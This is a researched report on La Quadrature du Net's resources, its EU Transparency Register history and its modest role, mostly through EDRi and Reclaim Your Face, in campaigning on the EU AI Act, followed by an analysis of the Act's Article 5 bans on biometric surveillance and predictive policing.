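# La Quadrature du Net and the EU AI Act: its campaign, its resources and its Transparency Register entry

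## The association, its resources and its entry in the EU lobbying register

La Quadrature du Net (LQDN) is a French association that campaigns against surveillance and censorship by states and private companies. Half a dozen activists started it as a collective in 2008, and one of their first campaigns was against the HADOPI law, which set up a French authority to pursue people who share copyrighted files online. The collective became a declared association in 2013 and opened its membership in early 2018. Its office is in Paris. La Quadrature du Net's *About us* places the group at the crossroads of the free-software movement, with its hacker ethic, and human rights associations. The group publishes legal and political analyses, takes them to parliamentarians, courts, the French government and the European Commission, and trains other activists.

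Surveillance in France takes up much of this work. In 2019 LQDN launched Technopolice, an initiative against police technology, which now has local groups in several French cities and in Brussels. LQDN also goes to court. In July 2024 the Orléans Administrative Court ruled against the city's "audiosurveillance" system, a set of microphones with sound-analysis software. The Grenoble Administrative Court then annulled the decision of Moirans, a small town in south-eastern France, to use Briefcam, a program that analyses video footage. LQDN had brought that case in 2021.

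LQDN belongs to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital-rights groups, and the two campaigned together on the EU's AI Act. The Act was never LQDN's main focus. LQDN wrote in its *2024 Activity Report*, which covers the year the law was adopted, that it "did not follow this issue in detail".

### The AI Act and two kinds of surveillance

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Companies may sell high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses asylum claims, but they and their customers take on duties such as risk management, record-keeping and registration. Lighter transparency rules apply to systems such as chatbots, whose providers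 must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. The Act places no new duties on most other software. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have a separate chapter. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023 with a longer list of bans than the Commission had proposed. The three institutions then negotiated in closed talks, known as a trilogue, and reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the text in March 2024, and the Council gave it final approval on 21 May 2024. The Act entered into force that August, but its duties apply in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the legislators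 set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. Before that date, the institutions were already considering amendments, known as the "AI Omnibus", which reopened the argument about delay, according to IAPP's *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*. LQDN counts this package among the "simplification" measures that it regards as a pretext for deregulation.

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing a bodily trait such as the face or gait with a database of known people. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count, since the phone only confirms that the user is who they claim to be. Identification is "real-time" when capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay, and "post" when someone runs the software on recordings afterwards.

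Algorithmic video surveillance (AVS, or VSA in French) is software that analyses camera images to detect people, objects or behaviour. Some AVS does not identify anyone, such as a program that estimates the size of a crowd or raises an alert when somebody falls down. In practice, detection and identification can be closely linked. In 2024, LQDN complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, about Prevent PCP, a public contract for AVS in large European railway stations, including Paris Gare du Nord. The stated purpose was to spot abandoned luggage, but according to LQDN, the method was to identify and track the luggage's owners.

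AVS is also a campaigners' term, and the AI Act does not use it. La Quadrature du Net (2024) noted that the French government and the CNIL preferred "intelligent videosurveillance", but that many journalists had adopted its own wording. A year later, it added that politicians had begun to use the term too.

### How the Transparency Register works

The EU Transparency Register is a public database of "interest representatives", meaning organisations, associations, groups and self-employed people who try to influence EU policy and decisions. It is meant to show which interests they represent, on whose behalf and with what resources. Parliament and the Commission opened it in 2011. The Council joined under a new agreement that has applied since July 2021.

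No law forces anyone to register, but the EU institutions reserve some kinds of access for those who do. Commissioners and their private offices meet only registered lobbyists. Under the guidelines of the EU Transparency Register, an organisation also needs an entry to apply for long-term passes to Parliament, speak at its committees' public hearings or take part in its intergroups, which are informal cross-party gatherings of members. The guidelines only recommend that respondents to a Commission public consultation give a registration number. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, put the number of registered organisations at over 17,000 and pointed out that members of Parliament may still meet unregistered lobbyists.

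Without a Transparency Register entry, LQDN can sue in French courts, publish criticism of a draft regulation and sign an open letter to the Parliament. It would need an entry to meet a Commissioner or hold a long-term Parliament pass.

A registrant states its aims, the EU files it follows and the number of people who work on them, counted in full-time equivalents (two half-time employees make one). Companies, trade associations and others that represent commercial interests declare what they spend on lobbying the EU. Other bodies declare their total budget and main sources of funding, and name any contributor who gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the budget. A small charity's figure therefore includes its rent and web servers, while a large manufacturer's covers only its EU lobbying. Transparency International EU, which runs Integrity Watch's *EU Lobbyists*, a search tool built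 on the register, cautions that comparing the two kinds of figure is misleading.

A joint secretariat, staffed by the three institutions, manages the entries. Anyone can complain to it that a registrant has broken the code of conduct, and it can investigate and remove the registrant, but it does not audit the accounts of the 17,000 registrants. LobbyFacts, a database that two groups critical of corporate lobbying run on the register's data, carries a notice that registrants declare almost all of the information themselves and that it may not have been verified. The data on Parliament passes and meetings with the Commission come from the institutions. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), training material for journalists, describes the register as voluntary, not legally binding and weak in its sanctions. Its example is MCC Brussels, a think tank that, by its account, operated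 without registering and failed to disclose its funding. The secretariat opened an investigation after Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the two groups behind LobbyFacts, complained.

Euronews (2025) reported that in January 2025 the Commission widened its disclosure of meetings with lobbyists from about 400 top officials to around 1,500. Parliament's side still has a gap. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found in 2024 that the register's public website lacked individual meetings with members of Parliament and the history of organisations that had left and registered again. The missing history matters for anyone looking for an association whose entry dates from the register's early years.

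### LQDN's own entry

LQDN had joined the Transparency Register by October 2012, when it entered the number 78427782470-42 in an optional field on a Commission form. The completed form was published as La Quadrature du Net's *Public consultation on specific aspects of transparency, traffic management and switching* (2012). In it, LQDN described itself as an advocacy group defending citizens' rights and freedoms on the internet, established in France and acting in the European Union.

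Searches found no current entry, so there is no first registration date, category, declared budget, staff, EU files, Parliament passes or Commission meetings to report. The old number is little evidence of whether the association is registered now. Registrants must keep their data up to date, and the secretariat removes those that do not. Organisations that returned after removal used to receive a new number. Since January 2025 they can reactivate their registration under the old one, according to the EU Transparency Register's *Transparency Register gets a new feature* (2025).

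The 2012 form shows how LQDN lobbied directly when Brussels was more central to its work. The subject was net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The Commission asked which facts about blocking and throttling providers should disclose to their customers. LQDN argued that ordinary users would not understand the disclosures and that transparency was "not enough". It wanted to ban providers from discriminating between traffic, except during a temporary security threat or unforeseen, short-lived congestion, and to make them justify any exception to a regulator. A decade later, LQDN again preferred a ban with narrow exceptions to a duty to disclose when it criticised the AI Act.

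### Money and staff

LQDN's annual reports give the figures that the register does not. Like the register entry, they are self-declared, but they cover the whole organisation and describe each year's activities.

In 2024 LQDN raised €310,000 in donations, which it put at 60% of its income. That implies a total income of about €517,000, in line with the budget of around €500,000 a year stated on its website. Foundations supplied another 38%, or roughly €196,000, and some €10,000 came from elsewhere. The general funders that year were the Fondation pour le progrès humain, the Limelight Foundation, the Open Society Foundations (the philanthropic network founded by George Soros) and the Fondation Un Monde par Tous. The Digital Freedom Fund, which finances digital-rights litigation, paid towards a court case against the algorithm that France's family-benefits agency uses to score claimants. LQDN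 also receives Linux hosting and some technical support from Octopuce, a company led by one of its founding members.

La Quadrature du Net's finances worsened in 2025. Its *2025 Activity Report* records a net loss of €49,747.64, nearly a tenth of the income implied for 2024. The association attributed the loss to losing the Open Society Foundations, one of its long-standing funders, and to donation campaigns that had stopped growing, at between €230,000 and €260,000 a year, while it was paying a staff of ten or eleven. Its website still lists the Open Society Foundations as a funder.

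The drop from €310,000 to that range may be less steep than it looks. LQDN noted that about 14% of the 2024 money had come through a fundraising campaign by the Proton Foundation, but did not make clear whether it meant 14% of donations or of all income. Subtracting that money leaves about €267,000 if it meant donations and €238,000 if it meant all income, close to or inside the range for LQDN's own campaigns.

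As its funds fell, LQDN went from 11 employees (equal to 9 full-time posts) at the end of 2024 to 9 (equal to 8.5) at the end of 2025. It did not renew the fixed-term contract of the person who ran its work on ecology and digital technology. The research and campaigns officer who covered surveillance and artificial intelligence also left, and LQDN deferred the decision on whether to keep a post on AI to its general assembly in April 2026. LQDN also had 18 members at the end of 2025, who set its strategy and volunteer their time. It counted 679 hours that members had spent in meetings and at public events that year, and they did further work that was not recorded.

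The €517,000 is income, not a lobbying budget, and it pays for everything the association does: salaries, lawsuits, posters, local groups, research into welfare algorithms and data centres, and the servers of Mamot, a social network with almost 44,000 accounts. The association's case list for 2025 has four pending cases and five concluded ones, nearly all before French courts. Of the 33 articles that LQDN published on its website that year, 11 dealt with a French law on drug trafficking and the surveillance powers in it, five with AVS and three with artificial intelligence. In 2024 it published 54 articles, two of them about the AI Act.

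LQDN has moved its effort away from legislators even on AVS, the issue it is best known for. It planned a 2024 campaign of public awareness, political advocacy and litigation, but put most of its energy into public awareness because of "the difficulties of recent years in influencing political decisions". In 2025 two French bills with surveillance measures went through parliament at about the same time, and LQDN wrote that it lacked the resources to campaign against both. It campaigned against the drug-trafficking bill and only published analyses of the other, which would have extended the AVS trials begun for the Paris Olympics.

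It is therefore impossible to calculate how much of the budget went to the AI Act. The share in 2024 was probably very small, given the two articles and the association's statement that it did not follow the file closely.

### Beside EDRi and the digital industry

EDRi has the Brussels presence that LQDN lacks. According to LobbyFacts' *European Digital Rights (EDRi)*, the network first registered on 28 January 2011, as number 16311905144-06. For the 2020 financial year it declared lobbying costs of €300,000 to €399,999 and six people working on EU policy, equal to 5.5 full-time posts. Three of them held Parliament passes, and the entry lists 22 meetings with the Commission. LobbyFacts warns that costs and staff on this scale are "extraordinarily high" and that EDRi may have over-declared them.

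The entry covers the year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the files EDRi names in it are on subjects such as data protection, copyright and online terrorist content. It gives a sense of the network's size when the legislative process began, but doesn't show what EDRi later spent on the Act. LQDN was one of EDRi's members, which the entry puts at 44 groups with offices in 20 countries.

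The digital industry spends far more. Its companies and associations declared €151 million in EU lobbying in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which together run LobbyFacts, calculated the totals from the register. The AI Act was one of several targets of this lobbying, and by 2025 part of the industry was campaigning to pause it.

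| Who | Amount | Year | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQDN | about €517,000 | 2024 | Total income, worked out from La Quadrature du Net's own percentages |
| EDRi | €300,000–399,999 | 2020 | Lobbying costs that EDRi declared, from LobbyFacts |
| Digital industry | €151 million | 2025 | Lobbying costs that many companies and associations declared, from Agence Europe |

The table compares an association's whole income with two declarations of lobbying costs, made five years apart, one from a single network and the other from an entire sector. It therefore doesn't show that LQDN outspends EDRi in Brussels, and the evidence on passes, staff and meetings suggests the opposite.

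Despite these differences, the figures show the minimum size of the gap. If LQDN had spent all its 2024 income on lobbying the EU, which it plainly did not, the digital industry's declared spending would still have been about 290 times as large. The industry total covers many laws, so the ratio for the AI Act alone is unknown. Individual companies are a fairer comparison for a single association, and that gap is narrower but still wide. LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) lists 173 companies and industry associations, across all sectors, that each declare at least €1 million a year for EU lobbying. The smallest of these budgets is nearly twice LQDN's total income for 2024.

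## What the association did on the AI Act, alone and with EDRi

LQDN did little on the AI Act by itself. It wrote a few articles, helped to lead one European campaign and signed open letters, while EDRi and a handful of other groups did most of the drafting and lobbying in Brussels. La Quadrature du Net's *2023 Annual Report*, which covers the year of the main negotiations, says the association followed EDRi's campaigning and lobbying on the Act and signed its letters. The report's account of European work that year mentions an article LQDN wrote on another draft law, the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, but no article, amendment, consultation response or meeting of its own on the AI Act.

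In 2023, LQDN gave far more attention to a French government bill to legalise trials of AVS for the Paris Olympics. It sent every member of the French parliament a technical and political paper against the plan and spoke at hearings. It also got 355 elected representatives to sign a petition and helped organise an open letter in *Le Monde* from 38 international organisations, but parliament passed the law.

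### Reclaim Your Face and its citizens' initiative

Reclaim Your Face, the campaign that ties LQDN most closely to the AI Act, began before the Commission proposed the Act. EDRi published a paper against biometric mass surveillance in May 2020, and in October a coalition formed under the campaign's name to demand a ban. By April 2021 it had 60 member groups. Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) defines the practice as using people's biometric data to watch them without a target, or with an arbitrary one. The campaign lists LQDN and EDRi among the 22 organisations that lead it.

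In early 2021 the coalition turned its demand into a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal procedure for asking the Commission to propose a law. At least seven organisers, living in seven different member states, register the request. They normally have twelve months to collect a million signatures, with a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. Signatories give personal details so that national authorities can verify the signatures. If an initiative succeeds, Parliament holds a hearing, and the Commission must meet the organisers and reply within six months, but it does not have to propose a law.

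More than 43,500 people had signed the official initiative by 1 April 2021, early in the collection period, according to Statewatch's *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021). Three years later, La Quadrature du Net wrote in *With the AI Act adopted, the techno-solutionist gold-rush can continue* that the coalition united more than 250,000 European citizens, but did not explain how it had counted them. Campaigns often add names from ordinary petitions, which no authority checks, so the larger number cannot be treated as the official count. Even if all 250,000 people had signed the official initiative, it would have had only a quarter of the signatures it needed.

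An initiative can influence officials without reaching the threshold. LQDN recalled that in April 2021 the Commission promised to pay the "utmost attention" to the petition. Within days, the draft law followed, and it prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions. In *European Commission proposal for new AI Regulation shows exactly why we are*, Reclaim Your Face welcomed this as "a step in the right direction" and took it as proof that its arguments had "hit home".

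The timing fits, but nothing in the campaign is direct evidence that it caused the change. In *AI Regulation*, an article written no earlier than August 2021, La Quadrature du Net pointed out that people had talked of a moratorium in 2020 and that earlier versions of the proposal had gone further. The coalition may have helped keep alive an idea that officials were already considering.

### The joint letters

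LQDN was one of 52 organisations that wrote to Didier Reynders, the EU's Justice Commissioner, three weeks before the Commission published its proposal. They asked for an explicit ban, without exceptions, on the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of biometrics in public spaces. They also wanted legal limits on other uses of AI that violate rights, and wanted marginalised communities to have a part in shaping the law.

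The signatories tried to pre-empt a possible reply from Reynders, that EU data protection law already restricts the use of biometric data. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, prohibits processing such data, with exceptions such as consent. The signatories argued that companies and public bodies were misusing consent to justify mass surveillance. A separate directive allows police to process the data where "strictly necessary", but the signatories thought authorities applied this test badly. Activists therefore had to fight one system at a time. In Italy, they got a system in Como shut down, but the same use of the technology then appeared in Turin.

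EDRi sent its own response to the Commission's consultation that August. Its *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) listed predicting crime, inferring emotions, and invasive monitoring of workers and students, as well as facial recognition, among the uses that EDRi considered an unacceptable risk.

In 2022, while two committees of the European Parliament were preparing amendments, a coalition of 53 organisations wrote to MEPs. They wanted to extend the proposed ban on biometric identification from police to all public and private users, to cover recordings as well as live images, and to delete the exceptions. They also wanted to stop discriminatory or manipulative biometric categorisation (sorting people by traits such as gender or ethnicity). AlgorithmWatch's *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance*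 names only AlgorithmWatch, a German group, and Reclaim Your Face among the senders. LQDN helped to lead Reclaim Your Face, but that does not establish that it signed the letter in its own name.

Parliament's position of June 2023 contained many of the bans that the groups wanted, so they had to defend it against the governments in the Council. In July, EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* urged the negotiators to ban all types of remote biometric identification and predictive policing. The groups also wanted to remove a new step in the classification of high-risk systems, which they attributed to lobbying by large technology companies. The statement's co-drafters included Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and the Dutch group Bits of Freedom (EDRi, 2023).

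LQDN did sign the September statement on police technology, which Access Now's *EU policymakers* reproduces with its full list of signatories. They made three demands of EU policymakers:

- ban several forms of biometric surveillance, predictive policing and harmful uses of AI on migrants
- make police, migration and security agencies register their high-risk systems in the EU database on the same terms as other authorities
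- keep national security within the scope of the Act.

They mainly argued that errors and bias matter more when the state uses AI systems, because police and migration authorities can detain people or deny them asylum. They also argued that these systems are trained on records of past policing, and so direct more surveillance at groups police already watch closely.

On 8 December 2023, during what was meant to be the last round of talks, LQDN and 69 other organisations sent the negotiators an urgent letter. In Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023), the signatories accused member states of pushing to preserve predictive policing, biometric categorisation and AI "lie detectors" for police and border authorities. They asked the three institutions to reject any attempt to legalise discriminatory police AI, even if that meant no deal. Technopolice BXL, the Brussels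 group of LQDN's Technopolice initiative, signed separately.

In AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), the coalition compared the agreed text with its demands. The statement credits eleven people by name, from groups including EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty International and the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19. None is from LQDN, although the statement also thanks all the organisations in the coalition.

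| Date | Addressed to | From | LQDN's part | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2021 | Commissioner Reynders | 52 organisations | Signed | Statewatch |
| August 2021 | Commission consultation | EDRi | EDRi's own work | EDRi |
| 2022 | Members of the European Parliament | 53 organisations | Signature unconfirmed | AlgorithmWatch |
| 12 July 2023 | Trilogue negotiators | Coalition including EDRi | Signature unconfirmed | EDRi |
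| 19 September 2023 | EU policymakers | 115 organisations and individuals | Signed | Access Now |
| 8 December 2023 | Parliament, Council and Commission | 70 organisations and 34 individuals | Signed | Amnesty International |
| 3 April 2024 | General public and lawmakers | Eleven named contributors | Not a named contributor | AlgorithmWatch |

### What EDRi and its partners say they won

The coalition claimed some successes in April 2024. The first draft of the Act required only providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to register high-risk systems in the EU database. The coalition wrote that it had persuaded lawmakers to extend transparency duties to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. It also took credit for the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which certain deployers must set out how a high-risk system could harm people.

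Both gains have limits, as AlgorithmWatch and its partners acknowledged. Private companies that use high-risk systems do not have to register them, and the public cannot see what police and migration authorities register. Deployers must list the risks in their assessment but are not explicitly required to prevent them. In the last stages of the talks, negotiators removed a requirement to consult outside groups, including the people affected.

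The final law is closer to these demands than the first draft was, but comparing the two texts does not show how much the coalition's lobbying contributed. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and the EU's own data protection supervisor also backed Parliament's position on the bans.

Ella Jakubowska, EDRi's head of policy, claimed a broader success in her 2024 article for Reclaim Your Face. She called the bans "full of holes", but argued that the EU had accepted the principle of prohibiting AI that is incompatible with a democratic society, despite resistance from industry and conservative lawmakers. She also saw chances to keep the Act's loopholes out of national law, and announced a guide with more than ten opportunities for advocacy. LQDN, which helped to lead the same campaign, was much more pessimistic, writing that "little or nothing of the initial promises remains" and that the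 Act would do nothing to curb the spread of AI.

### LQDN's own case against the Act

LQDN had objected to the law's basic method since the first draft. In its 2021 article, it complained that the Commission was authorising dangerous technologies in principle and merely attaching conditions to them. Under what it called an "impact assessment law", anyone could deploy a system after evaluating it themselves. LQDN expected little from such evaluations, because the mayor's office in Nice had sent one to the CNIL only a few days before deploying facial recognition. It also objected that the draft gave citizens no means of redress, and it referred readers to EDRi and Access Now for fuller legal analysis.

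La Quadrature du Net did not give the titles of its two 2024 articles on the Act. One is the article it published on 22 May, the day after the Council's final vote, and the other is unidentified.

In its May article, La Quadrature du Net described the Act as a way to build a market for AI, with a chapter on supporting innovation and special rules that partly weaken the GDPR. It blamed the French government in particular, which had sought looser requirements in the name of digital sovereignty. The association thought the sovereignty argument misleading because Mistral AI, the start-up that France promoted as its national champion, then announced a partnership with Microsoft.

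LQDN also objected that the Act leaves much of the checking to industry. Companies largely assess the risk of their own products, and private standards bodies, such as the European CEN-CENELEC and the French AFNOR, write the technical rules. LQDN argued that industry has a free hand in these bodies, so it hardly mattered which French regulator would supervise the Act. It also believed that the law was meant to increase the "social acceptability" of AI as controversy grew over its effects on work, rights and the environment.

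The claim about the market is the easiest to confirm. The European Commission's *Entrée en vigueur du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) presents a harmonised internal market, wider use of AI and a good climate for investment as aims of the Act, alongside the protection of fundamental rights. The disagreement is over whether one law can serve both purposes.

LQDN overstated its case on self-assessment when it wrote that companies would be free to declare their systems harmless and escape all regulation. A provider that exempts a system on the Act's high-risk list must record its reasons and register the system, although the public cannot see the entries for policing and migration.

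The design that LQDN rejects can also be defended on practical grounds. AI includes spam filters and software that assesses asylum claims, and a single set of duties would be excessive for the first or too weak for the second. Risk tiers place the strictest duties on the systems most likely to cause harm. The law also needs technical standards, because it requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust without saying how to measure either. Specialists can write tests for both and revise them faster than legislators can amend a regulation. The EU has long regulated machinery and toys in this way. With self-assessment, authorities do not have to inspect every product before it goes on sale, and they can still investigate afterwards.

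This defence works better for product safety than for surveillance. A standard can set an acceptable error rate for facial recognition, but it cannot settle whether police should scan a crowd at all. Relying on standards has also delayed protections that legislators had already adopted. According to the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, late standards led the EU institutions to negotiate in haste to postpone duties due to apply on 2 August 2026.

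### From amending the law to resisting AI

LQDN had doubts about lobbying long before the Act passed. In a 2021 funding agreement, it described the effectiveness of its advocacy as "currently fairly limited" and said it wanted to do more to help citizens make themselves heard. It formed a working group on AI in autumn 2023, during the trilogue, but the group spent the following year developing LQDN's own policy line and planning a new coalition. The May 2024 article ended with a call to consider "other means of struggle".

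The coalition, Hiatus, launched in February 2025 to coincide with the French government's AI summit. LQDN drafted a manifesto "against AI and its world" and invited organisations that agreed with it to join. While Reclaim Your Face had asked legislators to prohibit particular uses of AI, Hiatus opposes the expansion of the technology as a whole and its effects on the environment, working life and human rights.

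In its first campaign, Hiatus joined other groups in opposing a French bill on the "simplification of economic life", which would have made it easier to build large data centres. La Quadrature du Net reported that the bill was on hold, without claiming credit for the delay. It considered the launch of Hiatus a success, but began to make the coalition more independent so that it could take up issues outside LQDN's own priorities.

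LQDN continued to do some work on EU law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU rules on data and AI that includes the AI Omnibus. Shortly beforehand, 127 organisations called on the Commission to halt any attempt to reopen these laws. Amnesty International's *Joint statement* lists Technopolice BXL as a signatory, but not LQDN.

LQDN gave its own view on 25 March 2026, when its legal specialist Bastien Le Querrec testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 9* (2026), he called the Digital Omnibus "particularly worrying" and agreed that it would relieve large companies without simplifying much. He wanted authorities to enforce the existing rules, above all the GDPR. As an example, he cited LQDN's 2018 complaints against big technology companies, filed on behalf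 of 10,000 people and mostly still unresolved in Ireland. He spoke mainly about personal data and referred the members to EDRi's analysis of the package, while Katia Roux of Amnesty International discussed the plan to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties until the end of 2027.

Three weeks later LQDN signed a letter defending the Act, which it had dismissed in 2024. According to EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), 41 signatories urged Parliament, the Council and the Commission to reject the AI Omnibus. The full text, in Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, criticises the Commission for skipping an impact assessment and proper consultation. One of its main concerns is the duty to register systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk rules. The Commission wanted to delete this duty. Parliament and the Council had both restored it, but would have let providers leave out information such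 as their reason for the exemption. LQDN's signature is consistent with its earlier criticism, because if companies can exempt themselves, a public register at least shows which ones have.

The institutions reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) reported in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the institutions had dropped some of the most dangerous changes but still weakened the Act's protections. EDRi, Amnesty International and seven other organisations asked Parliament and the member states to vote the deal down. Amnesty International's *EU* (2026) does not name LQDN among these groups.

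## The demand to ban biometric and algorithmic surveillance

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the AI practices the EU prohibits, and most of what LQDN and its allies wanted from the law concerned this list. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter, notes that the final Act contains more prohibitions than the Commission proposed, and credits groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in safeguarding rights. But several of the added bans are narrower than those Parliament voted for in June 2023, and Article 5 barely restricts software that analyses a crowd without identifying anyone.

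| Practice | What campaigners wanted | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live remote biometric identification | Ban for all users, no exceptions | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Ban for all users, no exceptions | Ban for police, with three exceptions |
| Identification from recordings | Ban for all users | High-risk | Ban, except with a court's permission in serious criminal cases | High-risk, with permission required in some cases |
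| Biometric categorisation | Ban on discriminatory or manipulative uses | Mainly a duty to inform people | Ban on sorting by sensitive or protected traits | Ban on inferring certain traits, such as race or political opinions |
| Predictive policing | Ban | High-risk | Ban, including predictions based on location or past offences | Ban on predicting that a person will offend from profiling or personality alone |
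| Social scoring | An end to the scoring of welfare claimants (LQDN) | Ban for public authorities | Ban for all users | Ban for all users, if the score leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment |

### Live identification

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The wording is in Prighter, a compliance firm's copy of the Act, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. Police may use it to:

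- search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable
- find or identify a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, such as murder, armed robbery or sabotage, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

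This is much closer to the Commission's draft than to Parliament's position. Parliament had wanted a full ban, but during the trilogue it considered accepting limited live use in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The campaigners did get a shorter list of crimes. The Commission's 2021 draft covered 32 categories of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and Annex II has 16.

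The prohibition applies only to law enforcement, although the coalition had asked for a single ban covering everyone. If a supermarket or a football club wants to match faces at the door, the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data apply instead.

The European Commission's *Recital 35* explains that police who rely on an exception need permission for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency, they can start without permission but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Mishcon de Reya also reproduces the rule that no authority may take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based on a match alone. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, and they may use it only to confirm the identity of the person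 they are looking for.

Under Article 5(5), police cannot use live identification until their member state passes a law that allows it and sets out the procedure. The state can allow it for all three purposes, some of them or none. The European Parliament and Council's *Règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) states in its first recital that member states may not restrict the use of AI systems unless the regulation expressly authorises them to do so, as it does for remote biometric identification. Campaigners who failed to get a complete ban at EU level can therefore still ask for one in France.

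In its May 2024 article, La Quadrature du Net described the three exceptions to the ban fairly accurately and called them the kind of "feet in the door" that governments later widen. Its conclusion that police had a free hand was too strong, because the exceptions require an authorisation procedure and a national law, neither of which the article mentioned. The article also made the ban look wider than it is by suggesting that it covered many uses of algorithmic video surveillance (AVS), although AVS that identifies nobody falls outside it.

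### The police case for exceptions

The main argument for live identification is speed. If someone abducts a child, police may have a photograph, hundreds of cameras and a few hours. They cannot watch every screen, and searching the recordings the next day may be too late. Supporters can also argue that the Act requires a listed purpose, a named target and outside permission, which is more than police need for many older methods.

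Opponents reply that software can find one face only by scanning all the others. If 100,000 people walk past the cameras and the software wrongly matches one in every thousand, it will produce about 100 false alerts, whether or not the wanted person is there, and officers may stop some of the people it wrongly matches. An error rate of one in 100,000 would reduce that to about one false alert. Better software therefore weakens the objection about mistakes, but it still has to scan everyone, and a person who fears being recognised at a march may stay at home even if the system is perfectly accurate.

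Confining the technology to emergencies is also difficult in practice, because a city has to buy and install it beforehand. After that, only the law prevents new uses. LQDN's worry about later extensions is a prediction about politics, so the text of the Act can't confirm or refute it, but the history of AVS in France gives it some support.

### Searching recordings

Parliament wanted to ban biometric searches of recorded footage, except when a court had authorised police to look for someone in connection with a serious crime. The final Act moved these searches out of Article 5. It treats the software as high-risk and adds a special rule in Article 26(10), which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out.

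Police looking for a person suspected or convicted of an offence must ask for authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours of starting. It can come from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. The Act does not require this authority to be independent, although it does for live identification. Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they have objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. *Article 26.10*, the copy of the rule on myctrl.tools, includes this exception.

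Article 26(10) covers any criminal offence. When the negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reported that police could search recordings only for people suspected or convicted of serious crimes, but the word "serious" is not in the article. In principle, police can therefore use facial recognition on old footage to find a shoplifter.

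La Quadrature du Net was right that biometric identification can escape the Act's ban when it is not done in real time, but it did not discuss the safeguards in Article 26(10). These are weaker than the safeguards for live use, but they rule out untargeted searches that have no link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a threat of an offence or a specific missing person. They would stop police from identifying everyone in a crowd without such a link.

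Police do not yet have to follow Article 26(10) because it belongs to the high-risk rules, which the EU deferred in July 2026 through an amending regulation (reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The Commission had proposed a sixteen-month delay, to 2 December 2027, according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 5 prohibited practices deployer guide*. Until the rules apply, data protection law and national criminal procedure govern these searches.

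### Inferring race or opinions

La Quadrature du Net's most serious misreading is its claim that Article 5(1)(g) "makes clear" that police can use computer vision to infer people's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. The article bans systems that categorise people individually from their biometric data to infer those traits, and it gives police no blanket exemption.

LQDN was referring to the exception at the end. In the version Prighter reproduces, the ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Recital 30 gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. Police can filter their photographs for red hair if a witness describes a red-haired man, but they cannot run software on a picture of a march to guess which marchers are Muslim or belong to a trade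 union.

The drafting is poor, however. Someone who read only the last few words could take them as a general permission for police to categorise people, and this reading presumably alarmed LQDN. The recital supports a narrower meaning, but recitals guide courts' interpretation of a law without binding them. The limits of filtering are also uncertain. Sorting photographs by hair colour is an easy case, but sorting them by skin colour comes close to sorting people by race.

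The ban also covers fewer traits than the campaigners wanted. It omits gender, which the coalition's 2022 letter had named.

### Predicting crime and scoring people

Article 5(1)(d) bans the use of AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, when verifiable facts already connect that person to it. Because of the word "solely", a police force could add one more piece of information to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies.

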